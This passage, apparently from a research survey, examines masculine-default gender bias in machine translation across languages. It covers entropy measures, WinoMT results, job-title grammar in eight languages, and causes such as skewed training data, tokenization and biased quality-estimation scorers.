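Cheng and Vlachos argue that the definition of similarity should match the kind of uncertainty under study. When they tested how well models translated names, the best measure compared only the names. By the same reasoning, a measure of gender uncertainty should compare only gender, including the gender of verbs and adjectives.

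A further weakness of the mGeNTE results is that the clear and ambiguous sets contain different sentences, so one set may allow more wordings than the other. WinoMT's clear and ambiguous versions differ only in the pronoun. Tower+ again had negative scores in all four languages tested, but they were close to zero in Spanish, Italian and Greek (−0.04 to −0.08), compared with −0.26 in German.

### The mechanic who called

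Staliūnaitė and colleagues illustrate their measure with the sentence about the mechanic who called about a repair, in versions with "he", "she" and "they". The table shows the similarity-sensitive entropy for OPUS-MT. One row is for its debiased version, whose developers had made its internal representations of job titles less gendered. In the ΔH column, the entropy for clear gender is the average of the entropies for "he" and "she".

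| Model | "He" | "She" | "They" | ΔH | Mechanic's gender with "they" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 0.75 | 1.64 | 0.74 | 0.47 | All masculine |
| French | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.00 | 2.00 | All masculine |
| Ukrainian | 2.41 | 2.75 | 2.38 | 0.08 | All masculine |
| Ukrainian, debiased | 1.57 | 2.05 | 2.03 | −0.11 | All feminine |
| Russian | 0.33 | 0.00 | 0.37 | −0.77 | All masculine |

Spanish and French fit the expected pattern for a biased model, because the mechanic's gender varied with "she" but not with "they".

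The other rows are harder to reconcile with the idea behind the score. With "they", the Ukrainian model produced only masculine nouns, yet its entropy was 2.38, more than three times the 0.69 that an even split between two genders could contribute. Nearly all of that entropy must come from variation in wording. The Russian model never produced a feminine form, even with "she", but it has the lowest and therefore best ΔH in the table.

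Debiasing the Ukrainian model raised the number of feminine translations with "she" from 72 to all 128, which is an improvement. With "they", the model went from using only masculine nouns to using only feminine ones, so it was as one-sided as before. According to the study, ΔH is positive here and correctly indicates increased bias. But the published entropies give a ΔH of −0.11, down from 0.08 before debiasing, which would count as an improvement.

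The debiased model's average scores are also easy to misread. In French, ΔH fell from 0.22 to 0.11, which suggests less bias, but it fell only because entropy dropped further for clear sentences than for ambiguous ones. Entropy for ambiguous sentences fell from 1.43 to 1.08, so the translations became less varied where they should vary. Gender entropy for ambiguous sentences hardly changed, from 0.08 to 0.09, and accuracy on sentences with a cue rose by half a percentage point.

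### How a strong default can get a good score

Even if the measure captured only gender, ΔH could give a good score to a model with a strong masculine default. The figures in this table are invented:

| | Masculine with "he" | Masculine with "she" | Masculine with "they" | ΔH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 100% | 50% | 95% | 0.54 |
| Model B | 100% | 0% | 95% | −2 |

Both models translate 95 percent of the people of unspecified gender as men. Model B still gets the best possible score because it always follows the pronoun when the gender is clear. Its entropy for those sentences is zero, so any uncertainty about "they" is large by comparison. A relative score therefore depends both on how well a model uses gender cues and on how balanced it is without them.

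This matters for Tower+, which made the best use of pronouns in the tests by Manna and colleagues but also had the strongest masculine default. Without a cue, it used masculine forms more than 90 percent of the time in Spanish and French, so any uncertainty in its probabilities seldom showed in its translations. These are the two languages in which ΔH separates it most clearly from the older models.

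The sampling cutoff of 0.2 can also hide uncertainty. If the choice between *El* and *La* is 85/15, the true gender entropy is 0.42, but the measured entropy is zero. Cheng and Vlachos used a cutoff of 0.02, and *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (2022) suggests a value around 0.0009. Repeating the test with a lower cutoff would show whether the older models are as certain as they appear.

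Entropy has given clearer results for ambiguity in meaning. Mo and colleagues used thousands of ambiguous sentences and phrases, including a Chinese phrase that can mean either "the cat that protects its owner" or "protect the owner's cat". They drew 50 English translations of each from eleven versions of the Qwen language model. In every version, average semantic entropy was higher for ambiguous sources than for similar unambiguous ones.

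Instruction tuning greatly reduced that variety. The base version of Qwen3-8B gave the cat the first meaning in 36 percent of translations and the second in 46 percent, while the tuned version used the first every time. Tuning may not have the same effect on gender, since TowerInstruct had a weaker masculine default than Llama2, the model it was built on. To test this, researchers would need to sample from base and tuned models with a low cutoff and report the share of each gender alongside the entropy.

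## How the preference differs from language to language

Languages differ in which words reveal a person's gender. A masculine default shows in Spanish as *el médico*, while in Russian it may show only in a verb ending. Languages also differ in whether a job has common masculine and feminine names or only one name. These differences affect which forms a translation system can choose and what a researcher can count.

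### "Doctor", "nurse" and "teacher" in eight languages

The table gives common singular forms, with the masculine before the slash and the feminine after it. Greek, Russian, Ukrainian and Arabic words are in Latin letters.

| Language | Doctor | Nurse | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | *el médico / la médica* | *el enfermero / la enfermera* | *el profesor / la profesora* |
| French | *le médecin / la médecin* | *l'infirmier / l'infirmière* | *le professeur / la professeure* |
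| Italian | *il medico / la medica* | *l'infermiere / l'infermiera* | *l'insegnante* (both) |
| German | *der Arzt / die Ärztin* | *der Krankenpfleger / die Krankenschwester* | *der Lehrer / die Lehrerin* |
| Greek | *o giatrós / i giatrós* | *o nosokómos / i nosokóma* | *o dáskalos / i daskála* |
| Russian | *vrach* (both) | *medbrat / medsestra* | *uchitel' / uchitel'nitsa* |
| Ukrainian | *likar / likarka* | *medbrat / medsestra* | *uchytel' / uchytel'ka* |
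| Arabic | *ṭabīb / ṭabība* | *mumarriḍ / mumarriḍa* | *muʿallim / muʿallima* |

Not every job has a simple pair of masculine and feminine nouns. Greek uses the same noun for male and female doctors and changes only the article. Italian *insegnante* ("teacher") also has one form for both, so the gender is clear only from other words, as in Rescigno and colleagues' example of an "old teacher", who is *vecchio insegnante* or *vecchia insegnante*. French and Italian speakers often call a female doctor *le médecin* or *il medico*, although feminine forms exist.

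The words for a female nurse in German, Russian and Ukrainian contain the word for "sister". In Russian, *medsestra* is also the usual name of the profession, so a system that uses it for a nurse whose gender is unspecified is partly following the language's vocabulary.

The next table shows which words reveal the doctor's gender in "The doctor finished the shift" and "The doctor was tired".

| Language | Article | "Doctor" | "Tired" | "Finished" |
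|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| French | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Italian | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| German | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Greek | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Russian | No article | No | Yes | Yes |
| Ukrainian | No article | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Arabic | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Some of these entries would be different for other sentences. French and Italian verbs of movement can show gender, as in *la médecin est arrivée* ("the doctor arrived"). German adjectives before a noun can too, as in *ein müder Arzt* and *eine müde Ärztin* ("a tired doctor").

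In some languages, a translation system seldom has to choose a gender. Dutch uses the article *de* for both men and women and doesn't change its adjectives for gender, so *de dokter* leaves the doctor's gender unspecified, like the English *the doctor*. Hackenbuchner and colleagues tested four target languages and found that Dutch was the main exception to the masculine default.

### Masculine nouns that also refer to women

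The Russian word for "doctor", врач (*vrach*), is a masculine noun that speakers use for both men and women. There is a feminine form, *vrachikha*, but it is colloquial and often disparaging. The verb can show the doctor's gender instead:

- *Vrach zakonchil smenu.* (The doctor finished the shift; masculine verb.)
- *Vrach zakonchila smenu.* (The doctor finished the shift; feminine verb.)

In Russian, an adjective before the noun usually stays masculine even when the verb is feminine, so a woman can be called *novyi vrach* ("new doctor") in such a sentence. Present-tense verbs have the same form for men and women, so the doctor in *Vrach rabotaet noch'yu* ("The doctor works at night") could be either.

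A program that looks only at the noun will label all of these sentences masculine. If a system used *zakonchil* half the time and *zakonchila* the other half, the program would still report 100 percent masculine translations. It would also mark a correct translation as wrong whenever the English has "she" and the Russian has *vrach* with a feminine verb.

Russian has no ordinary feminine noun for "doctor", so using the masculine noun is not evidence of a preference. The verb's gender is better evidence, though Russian also uses masculine verbs by convention when a person's gender is unknown. Ukrainian is closely related to Russian but has an ordinary feminine noun, *likarka*, so counting masculine nouns for "doctor" does measure a choice in Ukrainian.

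Spanish and French have less extreme cases. Stanovsky and colleagues list Spanish *sastre* ("tailor") and French *soldat* ("soldier") as nouns with no feminine form. Dictionaries include *sastra* and *soldate*, but both are uncommon. A system may always write *sastre* because the feminine is rare, but rarity doesn't explain always writing *el enfermero* ("the male nurse"), since *la enfermera* is very common.

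### Results across target languages

WinoMT, the test in which a pronoun reveals one person's gender, provides the widest early comparison of target languages. The table shows the 2019 accuracy of two commercial systems. The last two columns show how many F1 points higher Google Translate scored on men than on women, and on stereotypical than on anti-stereotypical sentences.

| Target language | Google accuracy | Microsoft accuracy | Men over women | Stereotypical over anti-stereotypical |
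|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 63.6% | 44.7% | 6.4 | 26.7 |
| German | 59.4% | 74.1% | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Hebrew | 53.7% | 48.1% | 7.9 | 37.8 |
| Spanish | 53.1% | 47.3% | 23.4 | 21.3 |
| Arabic | 48.5% | 47.3% | 43.7 | 16.1 |
| Italian | 39.6% | 39.8% | 32.9 | 21.5 |
| Ukrainian | 38.4% | 41.3% | 43.6 | 10.8 |
| Russian | 37.7% | 36.8% | 36.8 | 11.4 |

Grammar can't explain most of these differences. French and Italian show gender in nearly the same places, yet Google's accuracy was 24 points higher in French than in Italian, while Microsoft's was only five points higher. Stanovsky and colleagues suggest that German scores were high because German resembles English. Three of the four commercial systems had their best result in German, but SYSTRAN's best was only 48.6 percent, more than 25 points below Microsoft's.

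Hebrew and Arabic are related, but their results were very different. Google's errors in Hebrew mostly followed stereotypes, while in Arabic it did much worse on women than on men. The scoring may explain some of this difference. For Arabic, the program checked for *ta marbuta*, a letter that marks feminine nouns. If it treated every noun without that letter as masculine, it would have counted some words as masculine only because it had matched the wrong word. The Hebrew program had a different problem, since some masculine and feminine nouns are spelled the same.

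The Russian scores are probably too low, for the reason *vrach* illustrates. Native speakers agreed with the program on more than 85 percent of translations in every language, which limits how large the error can be. But Google scored only about 15 points higher in Spanish than in Russian, so scoring errors could account for a good part of that gap.

Oprea looked more directly at the role of grammar in a comparison of Google Translate and ChatGPT. The 175 test sentences, some of them in a gender-neutral language, include job titles, adjectives, ambiguous pronouns, words linked to prestige and nouns with one form for both genders. Oprea chose five target languages of different types and labelled the translations by hand. The masculine default varied with the target language and the kind of sentence, and Oprea concludes that grammar seems to influence the choice of gender without removing the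 default. The study is descriptive, and its results may not hold for other sentences.

Ordinary Italian often leaves gender unmarked. ConGA, the hand-labelled collection by Rescigno and colleagues, contains English sentences from TED talks that mention 1,023 people or groups. For 488 of these, TowerInstruct's Italian translation contained no word that showed gender. The main reason is that Italian usually leaves out subject pronouns like "you" and "they", and the remaining verb often doesn't reveal gender.

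When the Italian did add a gender that the English had left open, it was usually masculine:

| System | Ambiguous in English, masculine in Italian | Ambiguous in English, feminine in Italian | Masculine share |
|---|---|---|---|
| TowerInstruct | 215 | 35 | 86% |
| mBART | 221 | 29 | 88% |

These figures include pronouns as well as nouns, so they don't measure job titles alone, but they show that the masculine default extends well beyond job titles.

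### Translating from Basque, Chinese and Turkish

If something in English caused the preference, it should weaken when the source is another language. Basque is a good test because it has no grammatical gender and most of its job titles don't show a person's gender. A few do, such as *andereño* for a female schoolteacher and *maisu* for a male one.

*Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language* chose Basque equivalents for 78 occupations, translated WinoMT's English sentences with GPT-4o, and corrected the results by hand. It also replaced details such as currencies and emergency numbers with local ones. English sentences that differed only in "he" or "she" became identical in Basque, so the paper removed the duplicates.

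Claude Sonnet 4 then extracted the job titles and articles from the Spanish and French translations. It was right 95.5 percent of the time in a manual check of 100 sentences. The team determined the gender from the article, or from the noun's ending when the article didn't show it.

The systems defaulted to the masculine about as strongly in French as in Spanish. For housekeepers, the average GRAPE scores imply that 90 percent of forms were masculine in French and 85 percent in Spanish.

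In Spanish, the systems made both tailors and receptionists masculine more than 90 percent of the time. The feminine *sastra* is rare, which may explain the result for tailors. Vocabulary does not explain the result for receptionists, because *la recepcionista* is an ordinary phrase that differs from the masculine only in its article.

Strong feminine results were rare, and most came from mistakes or ambiguous words. The model MADLAD-400 had the highest feminine score for *ertzain*, a Basque police officer. It often wrote *la Ertzaintza*, the name of the police force, which is a feminine noun but doesn't describe a woman.

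The study also compares two Llama models with their Latxa versions, which are adapted to Basque. Adaptation raised the correlation between the gender of the Spanish translations and Basque employment from 0.07 to 0.27 for the smaller model and from 0.22 to 0.41 for the larger one. The paper suggests that the adapted models are more sensitive to gender patterns in the Basque context. They may just understand Basque job titles better, since a model that mistakes one job for another will often choose the wrong gender too.

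Chinese provides a similar test with more recent systems. For *A Chinese Challenge Set to Assess Gender Bias in Automated Translation*, presented at the 4th Workshop on Gender-Inclusive Translation Technologies (GITT 2026), Xu, Mendes and Hsu tested eight systems in February and March 2026. The systems translated Chinese sentences meaning "I recently got acquainted with a ..." into European Portuguese. The blank was filled with 45 job titles, a third of them for jobs in which more than 60 percent of US workers are women. Chinese job titles don't show gender, and these sentences have no "he" or "she".

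| System | Masculine translations |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 93.3% |
| Qwen3.5 | 91.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 88.9% |
| DeepL | 86.7% |
| Llama 3.3 | 86.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 82.2% |
| Google Translate | 82.2% |
| Ministral | 77.8% |

The average was 86.1 percent, which leaves about six feminine translations per system. A system that followed stereotypes alone would have used feminine forms for at least the 15 female-dominated jobs.

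Xu, Mendes and Hsu also tested the same sentence with 女 ("female") before the job title. All eight systems then used the feminine for all 45 jobs, so they could produce every feminine form even though they seldom used one without a cue. The results for Spanish tailors don't include this control.

Albayrak's *WinoTR* translates a Turkish version of WinoMT into German and Spanish. When the source text had no gender cue, DeepL, Google Translate and GPT-4o used feminine forms in 17.3 percent of the translations that Albayrak could label. The paper's text gives this as the figure for jobs stereotyped as female, but its table gives it as the figure for all jobs, which fits the other results better. If half of the labelled translations were for jobs stereotyped as female, the totals imply that about 30 percent of those and 4 percent of the rest used feminine forms.

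These figures are less reliable than the Chinese ones. Albayrak's programs could match and label only about 57 percent of all translations, partly because Turkish adds many endings to its nouns. When every matching method failed, the procedure assigned a masculine label, which may have made the masculine default look stronger than it was.

Together, the three studies make it unlikely that the wording of English sentences causes the preference, but they don't rule out an influence from English. Farkas and Németh point out that translation between two other languages often goes through English, so a Basque or Turkish sentence may be translated into English first. Large language models have also learned from a great deal of English text. The strongest evidence against an influence from English is that a dedicated Basque-Spanish model from the HiTZ research centre also favoured masculine forms.

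### When a neutral pronoun becomes "he" or "she"

Translating from a genderless language into English moves the choice of gender from the noun to the pronoun. *Assessing Gender Bias in Machine Translation* tested this in April 2018 with sentences such as Hungarian *ő egy ápolónő* ("he/she is a nurse"). The table shows how often Google Translate used each type of English pronoun, by source language. The rows don't add up to 100 percent because some translations had no identifiable pronoun. The last column is calculated from the others and excludes neutral pronouns.

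| Source language | "He" | "She" | Neutral | "He" as a share of "he" and "she" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 66.9% | 0.0% | 24.4% | 100% |
| Yoruba | 48.2% | 1.2% | 38.4% | 98% |
| Malay | 88.4% | 3.8% | 0.0% | 96% |
| Turkish | 62.8% | 2.7% | 18.7% | 96% |
| Basque | 5.5% | 0.4% | 58.6% | 93% |
| Chinese | 51.7% | 6.0% | 24.3% | 90% |
| Armenian | 82.0% | 10.0% | 0.7% | 89% |
| Swahili | 76.6% | 14.0% | 0.0% | 85% |
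| Estonian | 72.2% | 17.4% | 0.5% | 81% |
| Bengali | 37.8% | 16.8% | 25.6% | 69% |
| Hungarian | 58.3% | 34.3% | 0.0% | 63% |
| Finnish | 56.6% | 34.4% | 0.0% | 62% |

The target language is English in every row, so English grammar can't explain the differences. The Basque result comes largely from the test sentence, which literally meant "is a doctor" and contained no pronoun, so Google had to supply one and usually chose a neutral one. Only about 60 Basque sentences were translated with "he" or "she", and nearly all of those used "he".

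Finnish and Hungarian had the most balanced totals of "he" and "she", partly because of stereotypes. Both had significantly more "she" than "he" for healthcare jobs, and more "he" for jobs in science and engineering. Malay had "he" for almost everything. An overall share closer to 50 percent can therefore mean a weaker default, stronger stereotyping or both.

Farkas and Németh examined Hungarian more closely in April 2020 with 742 job titles. They argue that it would be unfair to expect a system with a single output to match a workforce that is 60 percent women. The best it can do is always write "she", which still misrepresents the 40 percent who are men. Their measure compares the system's error with this smallest possible error:

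Bias = (system's error − smallest possible error) / smallest possible error

In Hungary, 73 percent of statisticians were women, so the smallest possible error was 27 percent. Google wrote "he", which gave an error of 73 percent and a bias of (73 − 27) / 27, or 1.7. A system that always chooses the majority gender scores zero, even if the majority is slim. Such uniformity would count as bias under a 50/50 standard or under GRAPE with employment figures.

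The next table shows how often Google chose a pronoun that is wrong by this standard. The survey of Hungarian adults covered 100 of the jobs.

| Standard | "He" when "she" was expected | "She" when "he" was expected |
|---|---|---|
| Hungarian employment | 67% | 14% |
| United States employment | 73% | 22% |
| Hungarian survey | about 50% | 4.5% |

Google Translate's pronoun choices were closer to people's views of the jobs than to the actual shares of men and women employed in them. But Farkas and Németh found that capitalizing *ő* or omitting the article *egy* in the Hungarian sometimes changed the English pronoun. A result for one job in one sentence is therefore weak evidence, even if the overall pattern is clear.

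The Basque study also tested the reverse direction, translating matched masculine and feminine versions of 363 Spanish and 155 English sentences into Basque, and found little difference in translation quality. Five of 60 comparisons were significant at the 5 percent level, while chance alone would produce three on average.

### What can be compared across languages

Studies of different languages often report similar figures. Masculine forms made up 86 percent of the Portuguese translations from Chinese, 83 percent of the labelled German and Spanish translations from Turkish, and 86 to 88 percent of the gendered translations in ConGA. The strength of the masculine default may still differ between languages, because the tests cover different people. A third of the Chinese job titles were for female-dominated jobs, the Turkish test took its more even mix from WinoMT, and ConGA covers people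 in general.

The direction of the preference is much safer to compare than its size. Tests with different job lists, labelling methods and source languages all found more masculine forms than feminine ones. Comparing two systems that translate the same sentences into the same language is also reasonable, since most flaws in the test will affect both. Xu, Mendes and Hsu's results can show that DeepSeek used the masculine more often than Ministral in their Portuguese sentences, but not whether Portuguese has a stronger masculine default than Russian.

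Comparing patterns across jobs avoids some of these problems. For example, the correlation of 0.76 between French and Greek choices in the GRAPE study doesn't require the two languages to have the same overall masculine share. Comparisons of entropy are harder to interpret because Russian and Ukrainian verbs can vary in gender where Spanish and French verbs don't.

Social norms also differ between languages, and no labelling program can remove this difference. Calling a woman *vrach* is ordinary in Russian, but calling a particular woman *der Arzt* in German usually sounds wrong because *Ärztin* is so well established. French *le médecin* is somewhere in between. Three translations labelled masculine can therefore give readers quite different impressions of who the doctor is.

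A fairer comparison would use the same sentences for every target language and include only jobs that have two ordinary forms in each. Native speakers would judge the person's gender from the whole sentence, with "not shown" as a possible answer. Researchers would also add "female" to each source sentence, as in the Chinese test, to check that the system can produce the feminine form.

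## Where the preference comes from

Systems from many developers favor masculine forms in Spanish, French, Greek, Portuguese and other languages, which suggests that the causes lie in steps that most developers share. Developers train on human translations, cut words into smaller pieces, and often use automatic quality scores to choose training data or outputs. Each step could push a system towards masculine forms. In some cases researchers changed one step and measured the result, which is causal evidence. In others they found only a correlation, such as between rare word forms and translation errors, which a third factor might explain.

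### More masculine words in the training text

Europarl, a collection of European Parliament speeches and their translations, is a common source of training data. In *Getting Gender Right in Neural Machine Translation*, Vanmassenhove, Hardmeier and Way (2019) matched Europarl sentences with records of who was speaking. Men spoke 67.39 percent of the 1.44 million English-French sentences. Women's share was 32 or 33 percent in all ten language pairs they used for experiments. It varied so little because the pairs mostly contain the same speeches.

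This imbalance matters most for sentences about the speaker, such as "I am happy", which in French is *je suis heureux* when a man says it and *je suis heureuse* when a woman does. The imbalance doesn't show how often the speeches mention male and female doctors.

Derner, Sansalvador de la Fuente and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Large Language Models to Measure Gender Representation Bias in Gendered Language*, counted the words for people instead. They drew two samples of 1,000 sentence pairs from each of four Spanish-English collections. GPT-4 Turbo picked out the Spanish nouns and pronouns that refer to people and labelled their gender. GPT-4 Turbo handled 89 percent of the nouns and pronouns correctly in 100 sentences the team had labelled by hand. For English, the team counted nine masculine words, such as "he" and "man", and nine feminine ones. The table combines the two samples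 from each collection.

| Collection | Spanish, masculine / feminine | Masculine share | English, masculine / feminine | Masculine share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Europarl | 1,128 / 285 | 80% | 70 / 49 | 59% |
| CCAligned (web pages) | 500 / 117 | 81% | 31 / 29 | 52% |
| Global Voices (news) | 1,699 / 383 | 82% | 265 / 185 | 59% |
| WMT-News | 1,637 / 293 | 85% | 448 / 137 | 77% |

The two methods differ, so the columns are only roughly comparable. Still, the Spanish is much more masculine than the English of the same sentences, as expected if it uses masculine forms for many people whose gender the English doesn't specify. One reason is the generic masculine plural, such as *doctores* for a mixed group, which Derner and colleagues count as masculine. A model trained on the Spanish texts therefore gets about four masculine words for every feminine one, even though the texts don't necessarily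 mention four men for every woman.

*The GENDER-GAP Pipeline* (Costa-jussà, 2023) finds the same skew in data for the news task at WMT, the main machine translation conference. It counts gendered nouns for people using word lists in 55 languages.

For job titles, the imbalance can be even larger. In *Exploring the Impact of Training Data Distribution and Subword Tokenization*, Eluz, Limisiewicz and colleagues (2023) counted the German names of 40 jobs in OPUS-100, a sample of about a million sentence pairs from the collection behind OPUS-MT. Half of the jobs are done mostly by women. The team found 1,351 feminine forms and only seven inclusive forms written with an asterisk. Their published ratio implies about 12,900 masculine forms, roughly nine in ten of all the forms counted.

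These counts fit the masculine default. Stereotyping probably has a related source, since Eluz and colleagues found that forms matching the stereotype for a job were more frequent than forms going against it. Vanmassenhove uses "coverage bias" for the shortage of women in the data and "social bias" for the stereotypes in it. Models can also pick up stereotypes indirectly, because they represent each word partly by the words that appear near it. If "engineer" often appears near words about men, its representation will reflect that, even in sentences that never state an engineer's gender.

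All of this evidence is correlational. It shows that the data and the translations lean the same way.

### Human translators supply a gender too

A model trained on Europarl uses masculine forms even when the English has no "he", partly because in many training examples the translation specifies a gender that can't be determined from the English sentence.

Saunders and Olsen (2023), in *Gender, names and other mysteries*, looked for such examples among sentences that contain a name, like "Taylor is an engineer". A program found capitalised words that appear in both languages, and then any gendered words in the translation that were grammatically attached to them. Annotators checked samples of 100 sentence pairs to see whether the gendered words really described the named person. Multiplying the program's counts by the annotators' results gives a rough estimate of how common these examples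 are:

| Training text | Gendered translation, no "he" or "she" in the English | Gendered translation, "he" or "she" in the English |
|---|---|---|
| Europarl, French | 6.0% of all pairs | 1.3% |
| Europarl, German | 3.9% | 1.2% |
| Europarl, Spanish | 4.4% | 1.2% |
| Film subtitles, French | 6.5% | 2.2% |
| Film subtitles, German | 1.3% | 0.6% |
| Film subtitles, Spanish | 1.8% | 0.5% |

Among training sentences with names, gendered translations are two to five times as common without an English pronoun as with one. The human translator usually knew who the named person was or could look it up, but the model has only the sentence, so it learns to choose a gender based on the other words, including the job title.

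Saunders and Olsen note that translators conventionally use the generic masculine for job titles when there is no particular person whose gender they can look up. *Mind the Inclusivity Gap* (Savoldi, Attanasio and colleagues, 2025) found that masculine forms were over-represented in the human Europarl translations it used. English also has a generic masculine. *Generating Gender Alternatives in Machine Translation* (Garg, Gheini and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a legal text in which a judge must certify that "he has familiarized himself" with something, where "he" may mean any judge.

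A model that translates every judge of unspecified gender as masculine is partly reproducing the human translations it was trained on. A sentence pair alone does not show whether the translator wrote *el juez* because the judge was a man or because convention calls for the masculine when gender is unspecified.

### Why copying the data need not exaggerate it

During training, a model assigns probabilities to the next token of a human translation, and the training procedure adjusts its parameters to make the actual token more probable. The penalty for each token is its surprisal, −ln *p*. Suppose that a share *f* of the training translations for a certain kind of sentence are masculine and the rest are feminine. If the model gives the masculine a probability of *q*, its average penalty is:

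L(*q*) = −*f* ln *q* − (1 − *f*) ln(1 − *q*)

The slope of this function is zero when *f*/*q* = (1 − *f*)/(1 − *q*), which means *q* = *f*. If 80 percent of the translations are masculine, the penalty is 0.500 at *q* = 80 percent, 0.640 at 95 percent and 0.929 at 99 percent. Training therefore discourages a model from exaggerating the imbalance, and a model that fitted its data perfectly would give the masculine form a probability of 80 percent.

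Real systems do exaggerate the imbalance in their training data. The Transformer that Vanmassenhove and colleagues trained on Europarl lost more than half of the uses of *présidente*. Decoding can cause such a loss by always choosing the likelier form. The model may also fit rare forms poorly, because the training data contains few examples of them and the model shares its parameters among thousands of words. When the feminine form of a job title is very rare in the data, the model may rely on the general pattern that nouns for people are masculine.

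The model's design also matters. Vanmassenhove describes a 2022 experiment by Costa-jussà and colleagues in which systems with a separate encoder and decoder for each language showed less gender bias than systems that shared them across languages. Both kinds of system were trained on the same data, so the result is causal evidence that something besides the data affects the preference.

### Does a model copy each word's own history?

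If models copied frequencies word by word, a noun that is usually feminine in the training data would usually be translated as feminine. Conti, Fucci and colleagues (2025), in *Voice, Bias, and Coreference*, tested this with speech translation systems trained on a single public collection, so they could count every form in the training data. They examined words that describe the speaker, as in "I have become a student", where Italian uses *diventato* for a man and *diventata* for a woman.

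In the training data, the masculine form made up 68 to 71 percent of the uses of these words on average. Yet for 86 to 92 percent of the feminine words the main system produced, the masculine form was more common in that data. This is not strong evidence against the system copying the more common form, because it had audio of the speaker's voice and often used feminine forms correctly for women. Most of the words are mainly masculine in the data, so most correct feminine forms had to be the rarer ones.

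Rearranging the published counts gives a better test. The table shows how often the system chose the feminine form of a word, depending on which form was more common in training.

| Language | Masculine form more common | Feminine form more common |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 173 of 394 (44%) | 24 of 46 (52%) |
| French | 130 of 317 (41%) | 22 of 38 (58%) |
| Italian | 140 of 332 (42%) | 12 of 25 (48%) |

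A word's own history made a difference of only 6 to 17 points. The groups on the right are small, and the speakers' genders may differ between the columns. Still, the result supports Conti and colleagues' conclusion that the systems learned a broad masculine preference more than a separate preference for each word.

They also replaced the encoder's output with zeros, so the decoder had no information about the audio and had to rely on the words it had already produced. The decoder then strongly preferred masculine forms. This is causal evidence that the decoder has a masculine default of its own, which the speaker's voice can override. A text system translating "The doctor finished the shift" receives no voice input that could override such a default, though nobody has shown that its decoder works the same way.

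The team's other systems, trained on the same collection, got 39 to 50 percent of feminine forms right, compared with 77 to 81 percent for the main system. They use a different encoder and translate into only one language each, and either difference could explain the lower scores.

### Feminine forms and word splitting

Translation models work with a fixed vocabulary of tokens. A tokenizer builds this vocabulary from a large text, keeping frequent words whole and splitting rarer ones into pieces. German *Arzt* ("male doctor") might be one token and *Ärztin* ("female doctor") two or three. The model would then need several correct predictions to produce the feminine form, but only one to produce the masculine.

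Eluz and colleagues tested whether this puts feminine forms at a disadvantage. Native speakers of German, Spanish and Hebrew translated the 40 job titles, which gave 45 to 67 pairs of masculine and feminine forms per language. The tokenizers of both OPUS-MT and mBART tended to split the feminine forms into more pieces. The difference was smaller in Spanish, which often just changes the ending (*consejero* and *consejera*, "adviser"), than in languages that add a suffix.

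The team compared the number of pieces with OPUS-MT's accuracy on WinoMT. The model tended to be worse at producing the form that goes against the stereotype when that form had more pieces than the stereotypical one. The correlations were −0.37 in German and Spanish and −0.41 in Hebrew. Comparing masculine and feminine forms directly gave weaker correlations, from −0.11 to −0.25, which could be due to chance.

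Word frequency could also explain why words split into more pieces are translated less accurately. Rare words are split into more pieces, and the model translates them badly because they seldom appear in its training data. After controlling for frequency in OPUS-100, Eluz and colleagues found no significant link between the number of pieces and accuracy, though with so few job titles they could have missed a small effect. They also cite Libovický and colleagues (2022), who found about as much gender bias in systems that read and write single characters as in ordinary ones.

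To get causal evidence, Eluz and colleagues made two modified versions of OPUS-MT. They trained the first further on translations of "He is the [job]" and "She is the [job]" in equal numbers, adjusting only the layer that represents tokens. For the second, they added all the job titles to the vocabulary as whole words before doing the same training. The table compares the original model with the second version.

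| Measure on WinoMT, original / changed | German | Spanish | Hebrew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct gender | 62.2% / 67.8% | 56.3% / 58.0% | 52.1% / 52.4% |
| Advantage of men over women (F1 points) | 9.6 / 1.1 | 16.4 / 14.0 | 12.3 / 10.4 |
| Advantage of stereotypical over anti-stereotypical sentences | 12.5 / 21.7 | 16.7 / 18.2 | 40.4 / 40.7 |
| BLEU (general translation quality) | 31.4 / 29.1 | 42.8 / 38.3 | 36.0 / 35.1 |

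Most of the improvement came from the balanced examples. Keeping the job titles whole narrowed the gap between men and women slightly further in German, but it lowered the BLEU score by more than two points and made the Hebrew results worse. Splitting therefore seems to be mainly a symptom of rarity. When a company publishes its tokenizer but not its training data, researchers can still use the number of pieces to judge roughly how rare a form was.

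The experiment shows that balanced examples can change how well a model translates gender. It is weaker evidence about ambiguous person nouns, because every training and test sentence that counted towards the gap between men and women had a gendered pronoun. The extra training also used job titles from the test. In German, the gap between men and women shrank, but the advantage for stereotypical sentences grew from 12.5 to 21.7 points.

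### Quality scores that favor the masculine

Developers use quality estimation, which scores translations without a human reference translation, to discard bad training pairs, choose among several outputs and tune models. If the scores favor masculine translations, each of these uses could strengthen a model's preference for them.

Zaranis and colleagues tested eleven models that score translations, seven trained for the purpose and four general language models prompted to give a score. Each test item was an English sentence with two professional translations, identical except for the words that show a person's gender. When the English doesn't reveal the gender, both translations should get the same score, so the feminine score divided by the masculine one should be 1.

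Most models scored masculine translations significantly higher than feminine ones in most languages. This preference grew with model size in the CometKiwi family of scoring models, and larger prompted models favored the masculine more than smaller ones did. Most of the models also scored gender-neutral translations lower than gendered ones, even though neutral translations don't add a gender that the English leaves unspecified.

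Equal scores aren't always a good sign. The language model Mistral 7B had an average ratio of 0.9961, almost perfect balance, but mostly because it rarely distinguished between the translations. Even when the English revealed the gender, it gave the right and wrong translations the same score 85 percent of the time.

Other models responded to gender cues but made more mistakes about women. When a cue in the sentence made the gender clear, xCOMET XL still scored the wrong gender higher 10 percent of the time overall, and 1.8 times as often for women as for men. CometKiwi 23 XXL was the exception. It made this error 7 percent of the time, and slightly less often for women than for men.

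Cues in the preceding sentence were harder to use. When Zaranis and colleagues supplied that sentence with a machine translation of it, CometKiwi 22's error rate fell from 28 to 19 percent, but almost all the improvement was for men. With this added context, the model made 6.7 times as many errors for women as for men. The translated context may have contained masculine forms that caused errors.

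### The WMT 2025 dataset

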